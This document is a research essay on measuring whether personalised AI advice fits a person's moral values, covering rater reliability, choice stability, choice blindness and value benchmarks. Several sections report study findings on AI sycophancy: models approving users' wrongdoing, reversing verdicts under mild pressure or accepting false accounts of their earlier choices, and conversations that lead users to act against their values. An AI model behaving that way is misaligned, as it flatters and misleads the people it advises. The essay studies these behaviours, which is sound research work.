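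Individual ratings can reveal a minority view only if several people judge the same item. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) provides judgements from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts. Ten judgements are enough to detect an even split but not to measure its size precisely. If 30% of the population hold a minority view, the share in a sample of ten has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

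Russo and colleagues found that language models match people's judgements only where most people agree. They call this mismatch the pluralistic moral gap. They used the same Reddit dilemmas as for Dynamic Moral Profiling, but without value profiles, and compared how often people and ten models called the behaviour acceptable. The two rates were close when at least 90% of people agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the rate for GPT models differed from the human rate by about 34 percentage points, and the rate for a panel of different models differed by about 30.

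Some of this pattern is inevitable for a model that always gives the same verdict. If it sides with the majority, it is off by 5 percentage points when 95% of people agree and by 50 when they are evenly split. The models did somewhat better than that on divided dilemmas, but they often favoured one verdict heavily. Their reasons were also narrower. The ten values they mentioned most made up 81.6% of their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten, even though the two lists shared nine values.

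*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a language model's judgments of whether text was misleading with people's judgments. The model matched people perfectly on items where at least 80% of them agreed. Across all items, it matched the majority only 70% of the time for empty rhetoric and for paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

Evaluators sometimes discard items on which people disagree, because the labels seem unreliable. For dilemmas, this removes the cases where adapting to a person could help most. If 95% of people want the same advice, an AI that gives everyone the same advice can satisfy nearly all of them, but if they are evenly divided, it will disappoint about half. A model can therefore get a high score on a test made up mostly of easy cases, so evaluators should keep the divided dilemmas and report results for them separately.

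### Averaging several assessors

If assessors are judging the same thing and their errors are random, averaging their ratings cancels out some of the error. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability R of an average of k assessors from the reliability r of one:

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If the correlation between individual assessors is r = 0.33, the average rating from three assessors has a reliability of about 0.60, and the average from nine has a reliability of 0.82. Going from one assessor to three adds 0.27, while adding six more adds only 0.22.

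*Better Together*, a study of how reliably people apply the US standards for intelligence reports, shows the same pattern. The average of two people's ratings had a reliability of 0.498, which implies about 0.33 for one person. From that, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for fifteen, and the reported values were 0.608 and 0.897. A close match is expected, because the ICC for an average has the formula built into it. The 95% interval for two raters was very wide, from 0.196 to 0.799, so a reliability estimated from one pair of assessors is a poor basis for planning a study.

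The formula fails when assessors make the same mistakes. Suppose that a third of the variation in outsiders' ratings reflects how well each answer fits Ruth, a sixth reflects a shared liking for polite answers, and half is random error. The outsiders' agreement gives a reliability of 0.50 for one person, because fit and politeness both make their ratings move together. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.90 for the average of nine outsiders' ratings, but only 60% of the variation in that average reflects fit. Adding more outsiders can't raise that share above two-thirds.

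Language models can share mistakes too, as they did on Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios. In *TaP*, different models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people, but that doesn't show the models judged more accurately.

The formula also assumes there is one true score to estimate. Ten outsiders who rate how well an answer fits Ruth's profile are all estimating the same thing, so averaging their ratings makes sense. But if five loyal people rate the answer 7 for satisfaction and five rule-minded people rate it 1, the average is 4, which describes none of them. More assessors would make that average more precise, but it would still depend on how many of each kind took part.

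The Indonesian dilemmas, for example, had a kappa of about 0.18. If that is treated as the reliability of one person's answers, the formula gives a reliability of 0.80 for the average of 19 people's answers. That average would be a fairly dependable measure of how Indonesians like those in the study lean on each dilemma, but it wouldn't show what advice would suit any one of them.

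## Whether an assessor gives the same judgement twice

Two assessors with identical values can still disagree if either is inconsistent. An evaluator can't detect this from one judgement each. To measure repeatability, she has to show the same person the same pair of answers again.

### Hidden repeats

If Ruth recognises a pair she judged yesterday, she may repeat her choice just to be consistent. Evaluators therefore hide the repeats among new items and change details that shouldn't affect the judgement. In studies of who should receive a kidney, researchers swap the sides on which the two patients appear and shuffle the order of their features. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) used written dilemmas and gave the characters new names the second time.

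Swapping sides also exposes an assessor who always picks the left-hand answer. Her judgements would seem consistent if the sides stayed the same, but she contradicts herself every time they change. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were, then saw some pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. The researchers also included pairs of identical responses to check that annotators recognised them as identical.

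Consistency also depends on the time between repeats. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, people chose between snacks and saw some pairs twice in one session. The more trials between the two showings, the less often people chose the same snack. Repeats a few minutes apart probably measure mostly lapses, while repeats days apart also detect changes of mind, so a thorough test includes both.

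### How often answers change

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed the choices of 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions, held about two days apart. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two kidney patients who differed in up to eight features, such as dependants, past crimes and years of life gained. Six of the cases appeared twice in every session. In one of these, the first patient was obese but had no children, no criminal record and no drinking habit. The second had a healthy weight and three children, but had one drink a day and had committed two serious crimes.

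The researchers measured response stability, the share of times a person gives her usual answer when shown the same case repeatedly. If Ruth sees a case six times and picks the same patient five times, her stability is 83%. On average, participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They did so more often when each patient had several advantages, when their own priorities favoured the patients almost equally, and when they took more features into account.

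This measure makes inconsistent people look steadier than they are, because whichever patient they pick more often counts as their usual answer. Someone who tossed a coin at all six showings would average about 66% stability, not 50%, so a stability of 80% is closer to chance than it seems.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) found much the same in a smaller project, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, which analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in another, over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. People departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time when nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and 10% to 14% of the time in the four cases that divided participants most. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study answered all six repeated cases the same way every time. Few of the changes seem to have been misclicks, because participants had to confirm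 each choice and went back less than 2% of the time.

People are also inconsistent about dilemmas told as stories. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, in six situations. When they asked again about a week later, 49% of the ratings had changed, and 14% had crossed the middle of the seven-point scale, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The proportion that crossed the middle ranged from 8% to 20% across the situations.

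*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the closest test to a comparison of treatment and control answers. Participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, the AI had used personal information about the participant for only one answer. Ten people judged 75 of the pairs again three days later, and favoured the same answer in 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

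With so few pairs, the difference between 74% and 59% could be due to chance. Participants could also rate the answers as about the same, so some of the other 32% may have become ties rather than reversals. The questions were everyday ones rather than dilemmas. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a single choice between an adapted answer and an unadapted one shows a lasting preference.

### Whether the priorities behind the answers change

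Keswani and colleagues also measured model stability, which is how consistent a person's priorities across all her choices are between sessions. They fitted a logistic model to her answers from each session, much as an evaluator might estimate Ruth's value weights. They then used the models from two sessions to predict her choices in 10,000 random cases, and calculated how often the predictions matched, correcting for chance as kappa does. Model stability fell as the time between sessions increased, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

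Two models fitted to the same person's answers can differ even if the person hasn't changed, because 60 answers aren't enough to estimate priorities precisely. Boerstler and colleagues allowed for this by simulating people who followed a fixed rule perfectly. Models fitted to different sessions of these simulated people agreed on about 88% of cases, compared with about 80% for real people. The researchers took the gap as evidence that people change how they decide. But occasional slips by people with fixed priorities would also lower agreement, and the simulated people made none.

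Models of different people agreed on about 74% of cases, so participants seem to have resembled their earlier selves only slightly more than they resembled strangers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers used all of a person's sessions when comparing her with others but single sessions when comparing her with herself. Single-session models are less precise, so people are probably more like themselves than these figures suggest.

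Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on both kinds of stability:

| Answers to repeated cases | Priorities in the fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They relied on fewer features, after starting with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many features in much the same way |
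| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept using many features but changed the weights |

### Fatigue or a change of mind

The people who came to rely on fewer features may have grown tired of comparing all eight, or they may have learned what matters to them. By the fourth session, for example, a participant might look only at dependants because she is tired or because she has realised, after many choices, that they matter most to her. Keswani and colleagues point out that these explanations call for opposite responses. If she was tired, an AI should follow her earlier answers, and if she had worked out what she thinks, it should follow her later ones. Averaging her answers would be reasonable if the changes were random, but after a real change of mind it would produce priorities she never held.

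In the three most divisive cases of their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. In one case, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. This is slight evidence that people changed their answers because the decision was close rather than through haste, which should have made the changed answers quicker. Some of these people may have been indifferent between the patients, in which case choosing a different one each time doesn't show that their values changed.

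A third judgement helps distinguish a change of mind from a slip. If Ruth prefers "report him", then "speak to him first", then "speak to him first" again, she has probably changed her mind. If she returns to "report him", the middle answer was more likely a slip. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought participants back for a third round and analysed 241 of them. Participants who had crossed the midpoint of the scale between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of crossing it in the third as those who hadn't. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Most of the changes therefore don't look considered, although people may not remember or report everything that influenced them.

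An evaluator can also compare repeated judgements within a session with those between sessions, if she assumes that people's views stay the same during a session and that people sometimes make mistakes when reporting them. Researchers call this a true-and-error model. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* (Fisher, Larue and Schmidt, 2025) uses one to analyse choices between gambles.

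Suppose Ruth's two answers differ in 15% of repeats within a session and 21% of repeats a week apart. Slips alone would produce 15% in both. If c is the share of dilemmas on which her settled view has changed, her answers will differ in 85% of those and in 15% of the rest:

0.21 = 0.85c + 0.15(1 − c), so c = 0.09

She has therefore changed her mind about roughly 9% of the dilemmas. Both kidney projects repeated cases within sessions as well as between them, so their data would allow this comparison. But preferences can also drift within a session, as the snack choices show.

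The direction in which an assessor's ratings change can also be informative. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator rated some images again after six months, and the two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54. The researchers inspected the differences and concluded that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented their subjects. An evaluator who treated these changes as noise and averaged the two sets of ratings would lose some of the benefit of that greater sensitivity.

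But random errors can also look like a change in one direction. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* describes a simulation in which simulated people rated items, chose between pairs they had rated equally, and rated the items again. The chosen items rose relative to the rejected ones even though true preferences never changed, because the choices reflected small preferences that the first ratings had missed. The same thing could happen if Ruth gives satisfaction scores before and after choosing between two answers. To measure the effect, the evaluator could ask another group to give both sets of scores before choosing.

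### When someone secretly swaps the choice

Discarding the choices that assessors can't explain may not be a reliable check, because people can give reasons for choices they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 annotators to pick the better of two AI responses in 20 pairs each. For four of the pairs, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

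In 35% of the swaps, annotators gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, and in only 21% their reasons fitted the one on the screen. Most of the other explanations were too vague to match to either. Many annotators therefore seem to have remembered what they liked without noticing that the text had changed, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of the choices were arbitrary. The 91% isn't a measure of repeatability either, because Wu didn't test whether annotators would make the same choice again.

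The texts were also general chatbot answers, not responses to dilemmas. One pair explained why Lucifer is known as the morning star, which few people feel strongly about. People notice more when the subject is moral. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements. For example, someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of emails should be forbidden could then appear to have agreed that it should be permitted.

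Participants corrected 47% of these reversals, compared with the 9% that Wu's annotators noticed. The procedure probably explains some of the difference, because participants read each statement aloud and the experimenter repeated their position back to them. Even so, 69% missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of a view they had just given. Participants were less likely to miss reversals of their most extreme ratings, but they still missed nearly a third of them.

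Ruth would probably notice if an evaluator swapped her chosen answer for one that recommended reporting Martin. She might not notice if both answers recommended speaking to him first but gave different reasons. Her explanation of the choice would then be poor evidence of which reasons she had preferred. An evaluator who repeats a question also shouldn't remind her of her earlier choice, since she may defend whichever choice she is told she made.

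Wu also told each of fifteen language models that it had chosen the response it had rejected. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. But the conversation still contained each model's earlier choice and its reasons. When Wu had the models first answer with only a letter, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, though six models still rejected nearly all the false statements.

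In another test, Wu described the models' choices correctly but said that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. A model can therefore have an accurate record of its choice and still change it under mild pressure. An evaluator should have a model judge each pair in a new conversation and keep her own opinion out of the prompt.

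Reversing the order of the answers is a better test of a model's repeatability than sending the same prompt twice, because many models can be set to give nearly the same reply every time. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in AI responses, reversed the order for eight model judges. Their two judgements were inconsistent 31% of the time on average, and 24% of the time for even the best model.

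### The ceiling on agreement

Inconsistency limits how well any AI can match a person's answers. Suppose Ruth has a settled view on each dilemma but gives the other answer by mistake with probability e. Two of her answers to the same dilemma will differ when exactly one is a mistake, so the share that differ is:

D = 2e(1 − e)

If Ruth's answers differ 15% of the time, e is about 0.08, so an AI that always gave her settled view would match only about 92% of her single answers. An AI that matched 85% would be 7 percentage points short of the best possible result, not 15. Another person with the same settled views and the same error rate would agree with Ruth 85% of the time, as often as she agrees with herself.

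The table gives the limits for this slip rate and for the lowest and highest averages in Keswani and colleagues' study, counting every departure from a person's usual answer as a slip. The last column assumes that each option is right in half the dilemmas.

| Chance of a slip | Best possible match with single answers | Agreement between two people with identical views | Their kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
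| 6% | 94% | 89% | 0.77 |
| 8% | 92% | 85% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 80% | 68% | 0.36 |

The last row matches the earlier example of two people from the same group who each slipped 20% of the time. Their kappa of 0.36 is close to the 0.32 for the preferable action in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, so inconsistency could explain much of the disagreement there, though only repeat judgements could show whether it does.

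The calculation assumes that slips are independent and equally likely on every dilemma. If Ruth remembers a mistaken answer and repeats it, she will look more consistent than she is, and the calculated ceiling will be too high. Slips are also more common in hard cases. In the extreme, Ruth might always give the same answer to 70% of the dilemmas and choose at random on the other 30%. Her answers would still differ 15% of the time, but no AI could match more than 85% of them, because it could only guess on the random ones. So if her answers differ 15% of the time, the ceiling is between 85% and 92%.

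Asking Ruth three times and taking her majority answer helps when she has a settled view. If she slips 8% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time, so the ceiling rises to 98%. Asking again doesn't help with dilemmas where she chooses at random. For those, the evaluator should record that she has no clear preference and not count either recommendation as a mismatch.

Lasting changes of mind don't limit an AI in the same way. If Ruth never slips but has changed her view on 15% of the dilemmas, an AI built on her old answers will match 85% of the new ones, and an updated AI could match them all. Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For people whose answers and priorities were both unstable, errors increased with time in three of four tests. The individually trained models also erred 16 percentage points more often for these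 people than for those who were stable on both measures. Updating the models might remove some of those errors, but not the ones caused by slips.

Slips also pull preference ratings towards an even split. Suppose assessors prefer the treatment answer in 70% of pairs but choose the wrong answer by mistake 20% of the time. They will then choose the treatment answer in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of pairs. If the evaluator has randomised the sides, random slips can hide a preference for the treatment but can't create one. By Lee's rule, the evaluator would need nearly three times as many independent choices to detect a share of 62% as to detect one of 70%.

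## Whether preference can stand for alignment with a person's values

If the evaluator has randomised the sides, matched the answers for style and allowed for slips, and Ruth still prefers the treatment answer in most dilemmas, the evaluator knows what Ruth prefers. To conclude that the treatment answers also match Ruth's values, the evaluator has to assume that people prefer answers that fit what they care about. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about that assumption, and several recent studies have tested parts of it.

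### The case for asking people

Values have to belong to someone, so it would make no sense to say that Ruth values loyalty if she denied it with a clear head and full knowledge of the facts, and never acted on it. Similarly, if an AI recommends speaking to Martin and Ruth rejects the advice after careful thought, it would be odd to insist that the advice matches her values. On this view, her endorsement is the final evidence of whether advice matches her values, and questionnaires and alignment scores are only ways to predict that endorsement.

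However well an AI predicts people's reactions, someone still has to ask them how they react. Imagine an AI that forecasts Ruth's reactions so well that nobody consults her any more. Someone must first have compared its forecasts with her real reactions, and would have to repeat the comparison from time to time because her values may change.

This argument seems right, but it supports less than an evaluator needs. It implies that advice Ruth would reject on reflection doesn't fit her, but not that any advice she likes does. It also relies on the endorsement she would give with enough time and information, whereas a preference rating often comes from someone who has spent a couple of minutes reading two answers. A defender of human judgement can accept that quick judgements are unreliable and ask people to deliberate instead. A quick preference is then useful only as far as it predicts the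 considered view.

### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept. A preference ranks two options, which can mean that a person tends to choose one, likes it more, or judges it better all things considered. On any of these readings, the ranking doesn't include the person's reasons. Ruth might prefer "speak to Martin first" out of loyalty, because she thinks anyone under suspicion deserves a hearing, or because she dreads the meeting with her manager.

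These reasons lead to different choices when the case changes. If a man she had never met had padded the expenses, loyalty would no longer favour talking to him first, but fairness still would. If she could report him through an anonymous website, she would have no meeting to dread. An AI can't predict from her original choice alone what she would want in either case.

The evaluator can collect more choices, including a version with a stranger and a version with anonymous reporting, to estimate how much each reason counts. This covers only the reasons she thought to vary, and it can't show whether Ruth endorses them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work showing that choices alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, even if the analyst favours simple explanations. Ruth could be choosing as she does because she is loyal, or because she is rule-minded but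 afraid of conflict. She would want an AI to keep recommending a quiet word only if the reason is loyalty.

Preferences can also have gaps, where a person neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk severe poverty and a prosperous one with no political freedom. A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap from a tie. Suppose Ruth can't choose between her two answers, and the evaluator improves one by adding a sentence about how to open the conversation. If she had found the answers equally good, she should now prefer the improved one. If she is still torn, she has no fixed rate for trading loyalty against honesty, and no single number for each answer can represent her view, even though she would pick one in a forced choice.

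Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that preferences work well enough when people are willing to weigh their values against each other, as they do when buying groceries or planning a trip. But they limit this to choices without sharp moral dilemmas, which excludes the cases considered here. Some dilemmas may not leave a gap, though, and an evaluator can use small improvements to estimate how many do.

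Their third argument is that people construct preferences from their values when they need them. In their account, Ruth first evaluates each option separately for loyalty, honesty and whatever else she cares about. She then weighs these evaluations against each other, if she can, and finally decides. How she weighs them depends on the context. She may give loyalty more weight when thinking as Martin's friend than when thinking as an employee. Her preferences in the two roles could therefore conflict even though she cares about the same things in both.

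An evaluator can test whether preferences depend on a person's role by asking some participants to judge the answers as a friend and others as an employee. If the two groups have similar value profiles but opposite preferences, ratings collected in one role are poor evidence of preferences in the other. The evaluator could still use the ratings from one role for an AI that advises people in that same role.

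Preference ratings may still be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show that a preference doesn't fully describe someone's values, but a proxy doesn't have to. A patient's temperature can help a doctor follow the course of an infection even though it leaves out nearly everything about it. The evaluator needs to know how often, and in what circumstances, people prefer an answer that doesn't fit their values.

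### Preferences after reflection

One solution is to use the preferences Ruth would have if she knew more and had thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend aligning AI with such preferences where possible. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's related distinction between what people want and what they want to want. Ruth may want to avoid her manager but wish she were braver, and be glad that she feels loyal to Martin. Reflection can therefore distinguish a loyal woman from a frightened one even when they make the same choice.

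Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 150 Americans about AI for driving cars and allocating kidneys. More than a quarter called it essential that the AI decide much as they would "with sufficient time and information", and about another quarter called it very desirable. When participants chose between equally accurate AIs, a clear majority preferred one with human-like reasoning for five of 16 kinds of task, including advice on moral dilemmas.

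The wording probably helped that option, because the survey described its reasoning as that of "a thoughtful, informed person" and said the main alternative might feel foreign. The survey also didn't say that the AI would reason like the participant in particular. And people may not choose according to this wish, since Park and colleagues' participants hardly distinguished between advisors that gave the same recommendation for different reasons.

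Relying on Ruth's fully informed preference also has problems. Nobody can observe it, only what she says after, for example, a week's thought and reading two short essays, and whoever picks the essays can influence the result. She may still be torn at the end, in which case the evaluator should record that and not press her to choose. A preference formed after reflection is still only a ranking, so the evaluator also has to ask for her reasons. Even so, it is better evidence than a first reaction, particularly a first reaction to a flattering answer.

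### Flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being someone whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. According to an earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and unacceptable.

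The table shows the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales. The researchers measured willingness to make amends by asking people whether they should apologise, do something to improve matters or change something about themselves.

| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, source also varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
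| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one.

Because the researchers assigned approval at random, this is good evidence that approval raises ratings. It is weaker evidence that people prefer advice that conflicts with their values, because the experiments didn't measure those values. Reddit users' judgments determined who counted as "in the wrong", and some participants with real conflicts may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral reply, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect dislike of an AI that disapproved whatever participants told it.

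The imagined conflicts are more informative here. Participants rated the approving reply higher even though a crowd had already condemned the action. They hadn't chosen the action, so the approval couldn't match any values that had led them to it. It seems more likely that participants liked approval in general than that most of them privately disagreed with the crowd.

This is a problem for evaluations of adapted AI, because matching someone's values often means approving of what they did. Suppose Ruth has already kept quiet about Martin for a month. A treatment answer based on loyalty would probably tell her that she was right to give him time, and she might prefer it for its emphasis on loyalty or for its approval of her choice.

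Cases in which people acted against their own values can show whether they prefer answers that fit those values or answers that approve of what they did. Suppose Ruth lost her temper and told the whole office about Martin's taxis. An answer that fits her values would say that she let him down and should apologise, while a flattering one would say that he deserved it. If she prefers the flattering answer, her preference follows approval rather than loyalty. The evaluator can find such cases by asking participants beforehand about things they did and later regretted.

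She can also look at what the answers leave out. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering AI mentioned the other person less often and gave less attention to their point of view. An answer for someone who cares about Martin should consider how he would feel, so an answer that discusses only Ruth is suspect even if she likes it.

A reply's rating doesn't necessarily reflect how much it influences people. When Cheng and colleagues told participants that a reply came from an AI instead of a person, the participants rated its quality 0.64 points lower, but its approval affected their views of the conflict about as much. Maier and colleagues found much higher ratings for AI advice but no clear difference in donations.

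### Ratings before and after regret

People may also change their opinion of advice once they have followed it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, make value judgements that weren't authentically their own, or act against their values.

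A transcript seldom reveals a user's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such distortion. Ruth would create that potential if she asked Claude whether Martin was a bad person and accepted its verdict, or if she sent him messages Claude had written without changing them. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for distorted value judgements, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion.

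The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with at least moderate potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having actually made a distorted value judgement or acted against their values, but above average when they showed signs of having adopted a false belief, probably because they hadn't realised it was false.

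The low ratings partly result from how the researchers identified these cases. One common sign was regret, as when users sent a message the AI had written and then said "it wasn't me". People who regret taking advice will naturally rate it badly, and the method misses anyone who never noticed a problem or never returned to complain. The high ratings also don't prove that users like advice that conflicts with their values, because Ruth could leave the whole decision to an AI and still receive advice that suits her perfectly. Nobody rated alternative replies in the same conversations.

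The results suggest that users' ratings give little warning of these risks, at least until users notice that something has gone wrong. An evaluator should therefore collect a second rating after people act on the advice. If Ruth gives a thumbs-up to a draft message and sends it, the evaluator can ask a week later whether it sounded like her and whether she is glad she sent it.

The reward models that developers use in training may give little warning too. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited an AI to take over a user's judgement, and generated 32 responses to each. Selecting the responses that a reward model scored highly hardly changed the share that took over the user's judgement. This model was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so its scores didn't measure only what users like.

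### Learning the value or the surface

An AI can also misread someone's preferences when a value and an unimportant feature always occur together. Ashkinaze and colleagues give the example of a patient who chooses doctors because they take time to explain the options. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An AI healthcare assistant could learn either that she values making her own decisions or only that she likes family doctors, because both explain her past choices equally well.

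Their *Deep Value Benchmark* creates this situation on purpose and then breaks the link. Adapted to Ruth, it would work like this:

| Stage | One option | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, in which Ruth always picks the first option | Loyal and informal | Rule-following and formal |
| Test, in which the AI predicts her choice | Loyal and formal | Rule-following and informal |

In the test, an AI will predict that Ruth chooses the first option if it has learned that she values loyalty, and the second if it has learned that she likes informality. The researchers used 11 values, including justice, keeping promises and benevolence, and 20 pairs of surface features. They gave each model 5, 20 or 40 examples of an invented user's choices and then one test question. People who checked a sample of the options correctly identified the intended values and features 98% of the time.

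Across about 105,000 answers, the nine models followed the value only 30% of the time. Giving them more examples made almost no difference. Telling them to follow the deeper value raised the rate to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The rate also varied by value, from 51% for tradition to some of the lowest figures for keeping promises.

The examples fitted both explanations, and some people do care about tone, so a model that followed the surface feature wasn't strictly wrong. But a model with no leaning either way would have followed the value about half the time, so following it only 30% of the time shows a clear leaning towards the surface feature. Whether people would do better is unknown. In one check, people predicted the invented user's choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. The models date from 2024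 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Values and surface features are also less perfectly confounded in real choices.

If every answer Ruth preferred was both loyal and informal, an AI trained on her choices might learn to favor informality instead of loyalty, and later advise her, in a friendly tone, to report Martin. An evaluation that used the same kinds of answers would miss the mistake, because Ruth would still like the AI's loyal, informal answers. The evaluator needs some pairs in which one answer is loyal but formal and the other is informal but follows the rules, and can also ask Ruth to choose between them. If she picks the informal answer, the AI was right to attend to tone.

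The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed. Giving an AI a written value profile may therefore be safer than giving it a list of past choices, if the profile is accurate.

### The same verdict on different grounds

An AI that reaches the right verdict may have different reasons for it than people do. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected judgements and reasons for 500 short moral cases. Three people from a pool of five judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict 88% to 89% of the time. Pairs of people also agreed on about 88% of verdicts, so on this measure the models look almost the same as people.

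The reasons that people and models gave overlapped much less. For cases about everyday wrongdoing, both chose from ten moral principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two judges shared by the total number that either had chosen. If one judge picks harm and honesty and another picks harm and respect, they share one of three principles, for an overlap of 0.33. The average between people and models was 0.35.

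People's average overlap with each other was also only 0.42, so most of the mismatch between models and people reflects the variety of reasons that people themselves give. It is more telling that the models differed from people in a consistent direction, especially when judging excuses. In one case, someone who should pay cash at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often (38%), whereas the three leading models chose "morally wrong" most often (57%).

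When judging excuses, the models also mentioned promise-keeping much less than people did, and mentioned harm, respect and justice more. Suppose Ruth and an AI differ in a similar way. Both favour speaking to Martin first, but she does so because of the trust between them, and the AI does so because a report would harm him. If Martin is about to leave for a better job and a report would do him no harm, the AI may change its recommendation while Ruth still favours speaking to him first. Her preference for the AI's first answer would not have revealed this possible disagreement.

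The evidence is limited because the annotators shared a broadly Central European background and the majority verdict doesn't represent any one person's values. A model's stated reasons may also differ from whatever produced its answer. But Ruth reads the stated reasons, and an evaluator can check them against hers.

Many evaluations wouldn't detect such a difference. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) found that 75% of the papers it surveyed compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, and 48% asked for justifications. Only 19% tested whether a model could adjust its moral outlook on request, which adapting to Ruth requires.

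### A test of the proxy

An evaluator can test whether preference is a good proxy by comparing it with three other measures: an alignment score, the person's own earlier decision, and her judgement after reflection. The experiment could run as follows:

1. At least a week beforehand, participants complete a value questionnaire. They also decide what they would do in each dilemma and explain why.
2. The evaluator builds one answer from each participant's own profile and another from a stranger's. She keeps mainly pairs that recommend different options, and adds some that recommend the same option for different reasons.
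3. Participants choose the answer they prefer in each pair, and judge some pairs again a few days later.
4. Two weeks later, a random half of the participants read the best case for each option, written by people who support it. Everyone then decides the dilemmas again, gives reasons, and says which answer they would be glad to have followed.

The evaluator should compute the alignment score from each participant's decisions on a separate set of dilemmas. If she used the questionnaire she built the answers from, the treatment answers would automatically score higher. The participants who read no arguments show how often people change their decisions without them.

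| Which answer people prefer | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| The one that fits the alignment score, their earlier decision and their reflective judgement | Preference is a reasonable proxy for decision alignment |
| The one that fits their earlier decision, even when they later reject that decision | People are rewarding agreement |
| The one that fits their reflective judgement but not the alignment score | The score is probably faulty, and preference is the better guide |
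| The more approving answer, even when it conflicts with their values | Preference is a poor proxy |
| A different one when they see the pair again | The ratings are too unstable to test the proxy |

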